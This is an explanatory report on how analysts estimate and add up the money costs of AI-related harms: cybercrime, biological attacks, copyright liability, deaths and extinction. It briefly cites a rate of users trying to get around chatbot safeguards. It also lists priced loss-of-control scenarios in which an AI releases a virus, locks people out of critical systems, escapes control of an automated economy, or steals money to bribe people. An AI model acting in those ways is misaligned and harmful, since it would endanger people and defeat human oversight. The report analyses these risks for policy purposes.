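| Losses and repairs at businesses and public bodies | A 2025 survey of 2,180 UK businesses | $200 billion |
| Spending on prevention | Market research on security spending | $100 billion |

Using the FBI's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion as the baseline would cut the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $2.3 billion.

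The two baselines differ so much mainly because they count different things. The FBI adds up losses that victims report to it, and most of those victims are in the United States. Lukosiute and colleagues scale up the FBI's $16.6 billion to include unreported losses and the rest of the world, supposing that other countries lose as much relative to GDP. The result is $631 billion if victims report 10 percent of losses and $70 billion if they report 90 percent. The FBI's figure is therefore a minimum, and how much higher the true cost is depends largely on the reporting rate.

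Surveys of a random sample of people or firms avoid the reporting problem, but estimates based on them still require assumptions. The UK survey recorded costs only for each business's most disruptive incident. To get a full year's cost, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied by three, which they describe as a subjective judgement. The business part of their estimate would be about $60 billion if the worst incident were the only costly one, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected firm faces each year cost as much as the worst.

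The estimate for individuals contains an inconsistency. The US survey covered six types of crime, so Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the result up to include the rest. They list the six types as 14 percent of cybercrime against individuals in 2024, but their calculation uses 30 percent, from earlier data. With 14 percent, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion and the world total about $740 billion. That total is still inside their interval, but the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview would rise to about $100 billion.

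Prevention spending is a real cost of cybercrime, but a firm pays for its security software whether or not an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless spread the whole $500 billion, including $100 billion for prevention, across successful attacks. Leaving out prevention would reduce their $67.9 billion figure to about $54 billion.

The baseline is uncertain, and the choice of baseline can change a spending decision. A $5 billion programme that prevented a tenth of the harm a publicly available model adds would save $6.8 billion with the $500 billion baseline and $1.4 billion with the $100 billion baseline, so it would be worth buying only in the first case.

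### Why biological attacks get no figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks but decline to give a numerical result. For cybercrime, analysts can use records of real attacks to correct each part of the formula. But successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often such attempts succeed or how much harm they do.

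The lack of attacks sets an upper limit on their frequency, as Murray and colleagues point out, but the limit is loose. Twenty-five years without an attack would rule out only an annual probability above about 11 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Tests of AI models don't provide the missing evidence. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of written knowledge, but an attacker would also need materials and practical laboratory skill. If AI has raised the chance of getting through the planning stage to 90 percent, perfecting that stage would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth. The practical stages matter more, and the tests cover them poorly. Anterola and colleagues found no externally validated biological test that covers the whole process and that models haven't already mastered.

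The existing trials are also inconclusive. In Anthropic's trials with experts, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so both changes could be due to chance. A 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI help, but it tested much weaker models than those of 2026.

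Declining to give a figure is different from estimating zero. Anterola and colleagues think that the practical barriers are weakening, and they say the missing evidence is expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. A government that has to set a budget before that evidence exists can still use break-even analysis.

Other severe risks have similar gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that no relevant historical data exist on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It also warns against settling too early on a simplified risk score. Even for cyberattacks, the data don't cover the most extreme cases. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, to be catastrophic, an attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of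 any cyberattack on a grid so far.

Analysts who don't know how often an incident will happen can still estimate the damage it would do if some condition held. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti, considers what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build tools whose development is now the main obstacle to very damaging attacks. To turn such an estimate into an expected cost, analysts must multiply it by the probability of the condition.

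### Copyright claims, where better data exist

The data are much better for some everyday risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimate what a chatbot company might owe each year because users get its model to reproduce copyrighted material. Their example is a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send about 10 messages a day:

| Step | Estimate | Result for one year |
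|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million |
| Messages that try to get around the model's safeguards | 1 percent | 36,500 |
| Attempts that produce copyrighted material | 0.6 percent | 219 |
| Cases that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2 percent | 0.44 |
| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten, or half a power, and report a total of about $10,000 a year. They present the total as an illustration, though most of the inputs come from records. The 1 percent comes from about a million logged conversations, and the damages from 202 US court awards between 2011 and 2020. They estimated the lawsuit rate by comparing 3,944 new federal copyright cases a year with about 2 million takedown notices (requests to remove material from the internet).

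There are no data on what share of attempts to get around safeguards involve copyright, so the calculation assumes that all of them do. This assumption biases the estimate upward, but the calculation also leaves out ordinary requests that produce copyrighted text, which biases it downward. A company could estimate both that share and how often ordinary requests produce copyrighted text by checking a sample of its own logs.

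The error in the damages figure is probably more serious. Yu and colleagues averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very large ones. On that scale, the average of a $1,000 award and a $1 million award is about $32,000, but a company that paid both would have paid about $500,000 per award. Calculating expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their reported spread implies an ordinary average of about $400,000. The platform's expected liability would then be about $180,000 a year, not $10,000.

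Anyone with the list of 202 awards can correct this large mistake in a few minutes, but nobody could use a list of past cases to correct an estimate for biological attacks.

### Objections from the people who build risk models

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They argue that methods from nuclear power and aerospace don't transfer easily to AI, because those methods assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Adding up expected costs scenario by scenario leaves out any scenario nobody has listed.

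They also object that existing cyber risk models assume human attackers whose methods change slowly. Anterola and colleagues make a similar assumption by setting the extra attempts at 2 to 20 percent of the baseline. If AI agents could run attacks without people, the number of attempts would depend more on computing power than on the number of criminals. Ten times as many extra attempts would cause ten times the added harm if the success rate and the harm per success stayed the same.

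Another weakness is that simple models often treat their factors as unrelated. Suppose 10 percent of 100 attacks succeed in a quiet year, and 30 percent of 300 attacks succeed in a bad year. If the two kinds of year are equally common, there are 50 successful attacks a year on average. An analyst who multiplied the average number of attacks (200) by the average success rate (20 percent) would expect only 40.

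Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each factor depends on the others, can account for these dependencies, but they need many more estimates. A factor that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, one for each combination. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is already hard to get well-calibrated estimates (ones whose stated confidence matches how often they are right) from experts.

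These objections give good reason to distrust a precise total, but less reason to stop breaking the problem into parts. A single overall guess depends on the same unknowns, and it is harder to see which assumption is wrong. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied step-by-step probabilities, some of them from the study by Murray and colleagues, they got an 8.4 percent chance that an attack on a large organisation would succeed. Tests on the simulated network gave 60 percent for Mythos Preview. They used the 60 percent without explaining the sevenfold gap, but they published both numbers, so other researchers can try to find out which is closer.

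### Testing forecasts against what happens

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are useful partly because they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly damage doesn't change, the model needs revising. Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are good enough to test that prediction, since a rise from $500 billion to $5 trillion would be hard to miss. They are too imprecise to test the $67.9 billion estimate, which would be a 14 percent rise in a total that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to show increases of this size directly.

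Narrower tests could be more informative. If large organisations recorded both failed and successful attacks by AI agents, about 100 attempts would be enough to tell an 8 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. Counts of attackers and attempts could also show whether the human experts or the more cautious simulated experts made more accurate forecasts. These tests would need a shared definition of an attempt, because otherwise each group could count attempts in a way that favoured its own forecast.

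Outcomes can also show whether experts are overconfident. If experts give 20 separate 90 percent ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, analysts should widen the experts' future ranges before using them in a budget.

Forecasters also have to state which safeguards they assume. The $67.9 billion forecast is for a model that anyone can use, so low losses after a restricted release would not show that it was wrong. Online fraud can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise in crime would not confirm the forecast. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of specialists would then judge how much AI had added to each kind of crime.

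Researchers can test only some parts of a cost estimate for biological attacks. Controlled trials can measure whether AI helps people with laboratory work, and repeating them with each new model would show whether that help is growing. But the trials can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which affects the expected cost just as much.

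## Putting money values on deaths, extinction and harms without a price

Cybercrime losses and copyright damages are already measured in dollars, but the analyst has to put a money value on deaths, leaked medical records and rigged elections or leave them out of the total. Government agencies have a standard method for valuing deaths. It works for the small risks that agencies usually regulate, but much less well for a disaster that kills billions of people.

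### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to cut their risk of dying this year, often by about 1 in 10,000. Or they can use data on people's actual choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

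Suppose roofers earn $1,400 a year more than similar workers in safer jobs, and face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Ten thousand roofers together receive an extra $14 million for one additional expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14 million. If $400 of the extra pay is for working in bad weather, the value is $10 million. Problems like this make estimates vary widely. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main value of $11.8 million and a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

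The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's rules typically cut people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency adds that the value does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

The method fails for larger risks because people run out of money. Most Americans could afford $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, but at the same rate removing a 10 percent risk would cost $1.42 million, which most could not afford. The amount people will pay per unit of risk must therefore fall as the risk grows. But the amount they would demand to accept the risk may rise without limit as death becomes certain, so no single rate applies. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, notes that standard models of choice give a constant value of life only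 for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

The problem is worse when everyone is at risk at once. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, which is more than 160 times the world's total wealth, so humanity could not pay it. The $10 million figure is also based on what people in a rich country will pay, and most of the eight billion have much lower incomes.

Agencies can still use the value for measures that slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley consider measures that would cut the risk of a disaster killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over ten years. Each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points over the decade, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the range agencies normally deal with. Across 330 million Americans, that would prevent 181,500 expected deaths. At $7 million each, the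 benefit would be $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if discounted at 7 percent a year over ten years.

This calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025, and the rest to Americans not yet born then. The calculation also assumes that people care as much about 181,500 expected deaths from one rare disaster as about the same number of deaths from separate accidents. Shulman and Thornley think people may care more about the disaster deaths, because dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than dying in a car crash. The weakest number is probably the 0.1 points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement of what the measures would achieve.

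### How Posner priced extinction at $600 trillion

A widely cited estimate of the cost of human extinction comes from *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. According to Parson's review of the book, Posner took six billion deaths, doubled the number to account for lost future lives, and multiplied by $50,000 per life to get $600 trillion. That is less than a hundredth of the $80 quadrillion that comes from valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each.

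Nearly all of the gap comes from the $50,000. Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars for a life in a rich country, but cut it a hundredfold for any risk of death below 1 in a million. He gave three reasons, and Parson rejects them all:

- Studies of real choices don't cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, because at $5 million a life the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence is no reason to lower the value.
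- People tend to ignore tiny risks. Parson points out that they often overestimate a tiny risk if it is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded.
- The value of life changes for very large risks, so it might also change for very small ones. But the models that predict the change for large risks predict a constant value for small ones.

The cut produces strange results. Posner priced a smaller asteroid strike, which kills 1.5 billion people, at $3 quadrillion, using $2 million per life because the strike's probability is above 1 in a million a year. By these figures, killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. In a talk reported in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he priced a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

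Posner used the reduced value only as a lower bound, to show that even a very low price for extinction would justify more spending on asteroid defence. People who quote $600 trillion as the cost of extinction are treating his lower bound as his estimate.

The $50,000 figure is an even worse fit for AI. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential at 10 percent over the next century. That is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times Posner's threshold. Even if Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still exceed the threshold, so Posner's rule would give no reason to use $50,000.

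| Method | Calculation | Cost of extinction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wealth | Everything people owned in 2025 | $487 trillion | The value of the lives themselves |
| Posner's lower bound | 12 billion lives at $50,000 | $600 trillion | Future people beyond the first six billion |
| Posner without the hundredfold cut | 12 billion lives at $5 million | $60 quadrillion | Future people beyond the first six billion |
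| A typical US value for everyone alive | 8 billion lives at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | All future people |

Counting future people could change the estimated cost more than anything else in the table. Posner's doubling adds only six billion of them, fewer than the number of people alive today. If humanity would otherwise last for thousands of years, and if each life that never happens counts as a loss, the cost could be many times higher than any of these figures. Many people reject the idea that a life that never happens is a loss. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on this idea in any case, because it would justify imposing extreme costs on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

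### Apollo Research's twelve scenarios

Research on AI has used Posner's $600 trillion figure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Twelve were concrete enough to price. Four of these end in human extinction, and each is priced at $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's wealth of $487 trillion.

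It is hard to say what this average measures, because one figure values lives and the other values property. Extinction would destroy both, so the cost should be at least as high as the larger figure, but the average is lower. Stix and colleagues give a range of $487 trillion to $600 trillion, which makes the estimate look quite precise, but ordinary US values for a life would put it more than a hundred times higher. Posner's $600 trillion is also out of date, because even at his value per life, today's population of eight billion would raise it to $800 trillion.

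They priced the other eight scenarios by comparing them with past events or by rough calculation:

| Scenario | Basis for the price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI releases a virus that kills 25 to 35 percent of people | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion |
| People shut down an automated economy that has escaped their control | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
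| A security AI locks people out of critical systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion |
| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | A loss of 1 to 10 percent of world GDP | $5.5 trillion |
| AI causes three months of blackouts in the US and EU | The value of the missing electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs in the US | $6.32 billion a year |
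| AI steals money to bribe people | The amount stolen | $3 billion |

The Great Depression estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. World GDP fell by about 15 percent between 1929 and 1932, and 15 percent of 2025 GDP is $16.7 trillion. Stix and colleagues call this extremely conservative, because the scenario describes decades of economic disruption and they looked at only three years. The estimate also counts the fall only once instead of adding up the losses from each year. If output were 5, 10 and 15 percent below normal in three successive years, the total loss would be about $33 trillion. Ten years at 15 percent below normal would cost $167 trillion.

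The methods also differ between scenarios, which affects how the scenarios rank by cost. For the deadlier pandemic, Stix and colleagues used Posner's value of $50,000 per death. At the $2 million per death that Posner used for more likely disasters, the same deaths would cost $4.8 quadrillion, nearly nine times the cost Stix and colleagues assigned to extinction.

Stix and colleagues say that economic impact may be an imperfect measure of severity, and suggest that later work could use health or wellbeing instead. They wanted to sort scenarios into broad classes on a chart with a logarithmic cost scale, and rough figures are good enough for that but not for setting a budget. Their report gives no probabilities, so its figures are severities and not expected costs. A $16.7 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $16.7 billion a year if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $16.7 million if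 it is 1 in a million.

A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) points out that economists are used to shocks from which people recover, as Puerto Rico could after Hurricane Maria. All the comparisons with past disasters involve shocks of this kind, but extinction would leave nobody to rebuild.

### Grading harms instead of pricing them

The cost estimate for the email assistant covers medical costs of $2,305 for each of 2.74 million extra cases of anxiety, but not the distress itself. Many AI harms involve no medical costs at all. For example, a hiring system might reject qualified applicants because of their age, or a faked recording of a political candidate might mislead voters.

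One alternative is to grade such harms by severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and grades each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy, differential treatment, civil rights and damage to democracy. Spot checks reported in Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, suggest that about 20 percent of incidents may have a grade one or two points away from a human's. Disagreements are more common for harms that are hard to count.

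Mylius also says that the grades are not equivalent across kinds of harm, so a 4 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical injury. Even within one kind, the grades only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

When grades are added up, the ranking of incidents can depend on which numbers the analyst assigns to the grades. Suppose one incident gets a 4 for privacy and a 1 for financial loss, and another gets a 3 for both. The totals are 5 and 6, so the second looks worse. If we relabel the five grades as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order stays the same, but the totals become 1,001 and 200, and the first incident looks about five times as bad.

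Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to compare harms without pricing them. They use the tracker's grades for 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three grades for each kind of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the description. They compare the ten kinds in two ways:

1. The first score is higher when more incidents have high grades. They calculate it separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.
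2. The second combines all three and measures concentration, or how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five grades. It extends the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

| Kind of harm | Score for high grades (direct harm) | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
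| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two methods rank these harms in exactly opposite orders. Environmental harm has the highest concentration score because almost every incident has the same grade, "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. If every incident had the same grade, the concentration score would be 0.462, almost exactly the score for environmental harm.

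Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration does not mean greater severity, but suggest it may help identify harms that deserve a closer look. A government that used the ranking to set priorities would start with the harm that recorded incidents almost never caused.

The first score is more useful, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem with adding grades. It spaces the grades evenly, so it is a simple function of the average grade and treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Neither score shows how much privacy harm is as bad as a given amount of physical harm, which someone dividing a budget between the two needs to know.

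### Should analysts price these harms at all?

The main argument for pricing these harms is that every spending decision implies a price anyway, and leaving a harm out of the calculation sets its price at zero. Suppose a city can buy a $5 million security system that would prevent $3 million in financial losses and stop 1,000 people's medical records from leaking. Buying the system implies that protecting each person's records is worth at least $2,000, while refusing because of the cost implies that it is worth less.

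Stating the price also makes waste easier to spot. If another city department pays $50,000 for each leak it prevents, moving $2 million from that department to the security system would protect 1,000 people instead of 40.

Opponents reply that some harms involve things people don't trade. A survey could ask older job applicants what they would pay to avoid age discrimination, but that implies they must buy equal treatment, when the law may already entitle them to it. The survey could instead ask how much money they would accept to give up equal treatment, but some would refuse any sum. Damage to democracy is even harder to price this way, because no voter can sell a fair election on everyone else's behalf.

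This is a good reason not to let a company discriminate whenever its profits exceed the victims' losses, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on enforcement. A regulator with $1 million for auditing hiring systems still has to choose which ones to audit. It can do that without putting a price on unfair rejections, by comparing how many each audit would prevent. But to choose between preventing unfair rejections and preventing leaks, it has to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one leak.

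Posner's $600 trillion price for extinction is a poor figure, mostly because of the hundredfold cut, which analysts can leave out. Some critics, as in a Mises Daily article, see the price as proof that the whole approach is absurd, but a flaw that analysts can remove is weak evidence for that.

A more serious objection is that the value placed on a life can depend on income. The US Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life as real incomes grow, because richer people will pay more for safety. If people in a rich town would pay $100 each to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and people in a poor town would pay $20, the values of a statistical life are $10 million and $2 million. A $30 million measure that prevents ten expected deaths would then easily pass a cost-benefit test in the rich town and fail it in the poor one.

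US agencies mostly use the same value for preventing a death, whoever is at risk. The EPA, for example, applies its figure regardless of age or income. This protects people equally, but it can make poor people worse off if they have to pay for more safety than they would choose.

Another approach is to give more weight to benefits for poorer people, as the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis did before it was withdrawn. *Why OMB's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that such weights would protect people unequally in new ways if agencies applied them to values based on evidence of what people at each income level will pay. The weights would not exactly cancel the effect of income, so some people's lives would still count for more than others'.

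Even when a single value is set for a life, people can dispute the exceptions. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult value, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The agency withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because it appeared to inflate benefits to support the rules the agency wanted (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

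For harms without an accepted price, the analyst can report the number of leaks or unfair rejections next to the dollar total and use break-even analysis. An official who values preventing a leak at $5,000 and one who values it at $50,000 could agree to buy the city's security system, because both values are above the break-even value of $2,000 per leak.

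## Adding separate estimates into one total

An analyst who has an expected cost for each kind of incident can add them up, and the total will be right even if one incident makes another more likely. Suppose an outage of an AI service and a wave of AI-assisted fraud each have a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, and each costs a country $100 million. They might have nothing to do with each other, or a single faulty model update might always cause both:

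| | Unrelated | Always together |
|---|---|---|
| Years with neither | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| Years with one | 18 percent | None |
| Years with both | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Average yearly cost | $20 million | $20 million |

The link makes a $200 million year ten times as likely, but it also makes quiet years more common, so the average stays the same. An analyst who is only adding averages can therefore ignore the link, though it matters to a firm that has to survive its worst year.

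Each estimate has to account for links between incidents before it is added to the total. Suppose a fraud wave has a 50 percent chance of happening in a year with an outage and a 5 percent chance in other years. If outages happen in 10 percent of years, the overall chance of a fraud wave in a given year is 9.5 percent. An analyst who studied only years without outages would use 5 percent and underestimate the expected cost of fraud by about half.

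Separate estimates add up to the expected total only if each one is an average. If an incident has a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $100 million, its most likely cost is $1 million but its average cost is $10.9 million. For ten such incidents, the most likely costs add up to $10 million and the averages to $109 million. An expert's "best guess" may well be the most likely cost.

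### How the sum can go wrong

It is easy to count one event twice when adding separate estimates. Suppose a country has 40 phishing attacks (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and 30 ransomware attacks, and each costs $1 million. If 20 of the ransomware attacks began with phishing, they appear in both counts. Adding the two estimates gives $70 million, but there were only 50 separate attacks, which cost $50 million.

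Analysts who try to avoid double counting can overcorrect. If both estimates leave out the 20 shared attacks, the total falls to $30 million. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) describes an earlier estimate of up to A$937 million for cybercrime by organised groups in 2016–17. It calls the figure conservative because the analysts tried to avoid counting costs already included under other crimes.

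Some costs don't belong to any one category. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, estimated the cost of each type of cybercrime but listed the cost of dealing with botnets separately. Botnets are networks of infected computers that criminals control, and the same botnet can send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline. If the estimates for three crimes had each included the same $10 million clean-up, the total would have included $30 million for it.

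Transfers can inflate a total just as they can inflate the cost of one incident, for example if one row counts a bank's loss and another counts the compensation the AI developer pays the bank for it.

Spending on defences against crime is a cost, so it belongs in an estimate of everything that crime costs society. But a total that includes it is a poor guide to whether to spend more on defences. Suppose a firm loses $10 million a year to fraud and spends $2 million on detecting it, for a total of $12 million. If it doubles its spending on detection and catches no more fraud, the total rises to $14 million, and fraud looks like a bigger problem than before.

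The two amounts can differ greatly. Anderson and colleagues report that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. They argue that a government should pay for more defence only as long as each extra pound reduces other losses by at least a pound. To apply that rule, the government needs separate figures for losses and defence spending, but the $500 billion cybercrime baseline combines them.

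Cost estimates from different years can't be added directly if the problem is growing. Suppose one kind of incident cost $10 million in 2023 and another cost $10 million in 2026. If the cost of the first kind grew by 50% a year, it reached about $34 million in 2026. The total for 2026 is then about $44 million, rather than the $20 million you get by adding the original figures.

Figures from different countries need scaling, which adds errors. When Anderson and colleagues had only a British figure, they usually multiplied it by 20 to estimate the world figure, because Britain produced about 5 percent of world GDP. If a scam is twice as common in Britain as elsewhere, multiplying by 20 turns a British loss of $10 million into a world loss of $200 million, when the true figure is about $100 million.

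Estimates also need the same baseline to be added together. If AI-assisted fraud costs $50 million, but criminals would have stolen $40 million of that without AI, then AI added only $10 million of the losses. Adding the full $50 million to $10 million of losses from AI outages gives $60 million, which is neither the harm that AI added ($20 million) nor the total cost of fraud and outages from all causes.

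One rough guess can make a total unreliable even when the other estimates are good. In 2011 Detica, part of the arms manufacturer BAE, estimated for the UK Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. Citizens bore £3 billion of this, the government £3 billion and companies £21 billion, mainly through spying and stolen business secrets. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012) reports that Detica estimated the theft of intellectual property, the largest part of the total, as a percentage of turnover. If the £21 billion were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from £16.5 billion to £48 billion, even if the other £6 billion were exactly right.

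Finally, some losses grow when incidents coincide. Suppose a country has two payment networks, and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If one fails, shoppers switch to the other and the loss is only $20 million. If both fail at once, the loss is $200 million. An analyst who studied each network alone would put the total expected cost at $2 million a year. If both networks depend on the same AI model and always fail together, it is $10 million. (When one cause hits many insured firms at once, insurers face a similar problem, called accumulation risk.)

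Other losses come to less than the sum of their separate estimates when incidents happen together. A factory that loses $1 million for each day it is shut loses $1 million, not $2 million, if two of its AI systems fail on the same day.

### Why cybercrime researchers gave no total

The UK Ministry of Defence asked Anderson and colleagues for their 2012 study after experts and journalists had widely disbelieved Detica's figure. The researchers defined the cost to society as the sum of direct losses to victims, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and defence costs. They listed estimates for about two dozen types of crime and defence but did not add them up.

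In the cost table of "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime", the rows for new computer crimes, such as phishing and fake antivirus software, add up to about $170 million a year for Britain. The next row, for online payment card fraud, is $210 million, and later rows are far larger and often extremely rough. The paper describes providing totals as "entirely misleading" because people might quote them without the caveats.

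Anyone can add up the British figures, and the result supports their decision:

| Group | Sum of the British estimates |
|---|---|
| New computer crimes | $0.2 billion |
| Payment card fraud and other crimes that the internet transformed | $3.1 billion |
| Botnets and general defences | $1.2 billion |
| Tax and welfare fraud | $13.9 billion |
| Total | $18.4 billion |

About three quarters of the $18.4 billion total is tax and welfare fraud, which existed long before computers. A minister who used the total to argue for better antivirus software would be relying mostly on losses that antivirus software can't prevent. The rows also cover different years, from 2007 to 2012, and some estimate what criminals earned, while others estimate what victims lost or what firms spent on protection.

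The total also depends on how the researcher defines cybercrime. In 2012 people in Britain already made most welfare claims online, and the government planned to move the rest online in 2013. If cybercrime includes any fraud committed over a network, then once all claims were online the total would include all of Britain's welfare fraud, about £1.2 billion a year, even if the amount stolen hadn't risen. Similarly, if people who cheat on their taxes start using chatbots to fill in their returns, ordinary tax fraud would count as AI incidents under a broad enough definition.

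Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) updated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. A state had released NotPetya, which caused large losses at companies as a side effect, and they also had to decide whether to count those losses as cybercrime.

They gave rough yearly costs per person instead of a total. Tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen hundreds of dollars, payment fraud tens of dollars and new computer crimes tens of cents. Defences cost tens of dollars, though co-author Clayton (2020) put the figure at about $100.

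These rough numbers were enough for Anderson and colleagues to argue for spending less on products like antivirus software and more on catching criminals, because defences against the newer crimes cost far more than the criminals took. The argument depends on comparing two costs of the same crimes, so a total would not have strengthened it. The comparison doesn't show how much to cut spending on defences, since some losses may be small only because the defences work.

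### Why regulators stopped banks from using their own models

Unlike the cybercrime researchers, banks did produce totals. Their totals were for operational risk, which regulators define as the risk of losses from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include fraud, lawsuits and software failures. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, used to let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against these losses, if its supervisor approved.

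The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets out rules for estimating banks' losses. Banks sorted their losses into seven types, such as internal fraud and damage to buildings. They combined at least five years of their own records (three when they first adopted the method) with data from other firms and experts' scenarios. They then estimated the loss they would expect to exceed in only one year in 1,000.

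The rules dealt with some of the overlaps. If a borrower defaulted and the bank lost more because it had mishandled the collateral, the bank counted the loss under credit risk and left it out of its operational risk capital. Banks also needed a consistent way to assign a loss that affected several parts of the business.

Unlike averages, estimates of losses in an extreme year cannot simply be added. In the example, the outage and the fraud wave each have a 1-in-20-year loss of $100 million. If they always happen together, the combined 1-in-20-year loss is $200 million. If they are unrelated, both happen in only 1 percent of years, so the combined figure is still $100 million. The Basel rules told banks to add their separate estimates unless they could justify their assumptions about how the losses were linked. A bank that persuaded its supervisor that its losses were largely unrelated could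 hold much less capital.

Adding estimates can also understate the total. Suppose there are two possible losses of $1 billion, each with a 0.08 percent chance of happening in a year. Each is less likely than 1 in 1,000, so its 1-in-1,000-year estimate is zero. But the chance that at least one happens is about 0.16 percent, which is more than 1 in 1,000, so the combined estimate is $1 billion.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed withdrawing the option to use internal models. The committee said the approach was too complex and that banks modelled their losses so differently that nobody could compare the results, which had eroded confidence in banks' capital figures. When the reforms became final the next year, the committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gave further reasons. Capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses,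 and internal models were bad at predicting some sources of those losses, including misconduct fines. The committee also noted that when a bank's own model sets its minimum capital, the bank has an incentive to make the risk look small.

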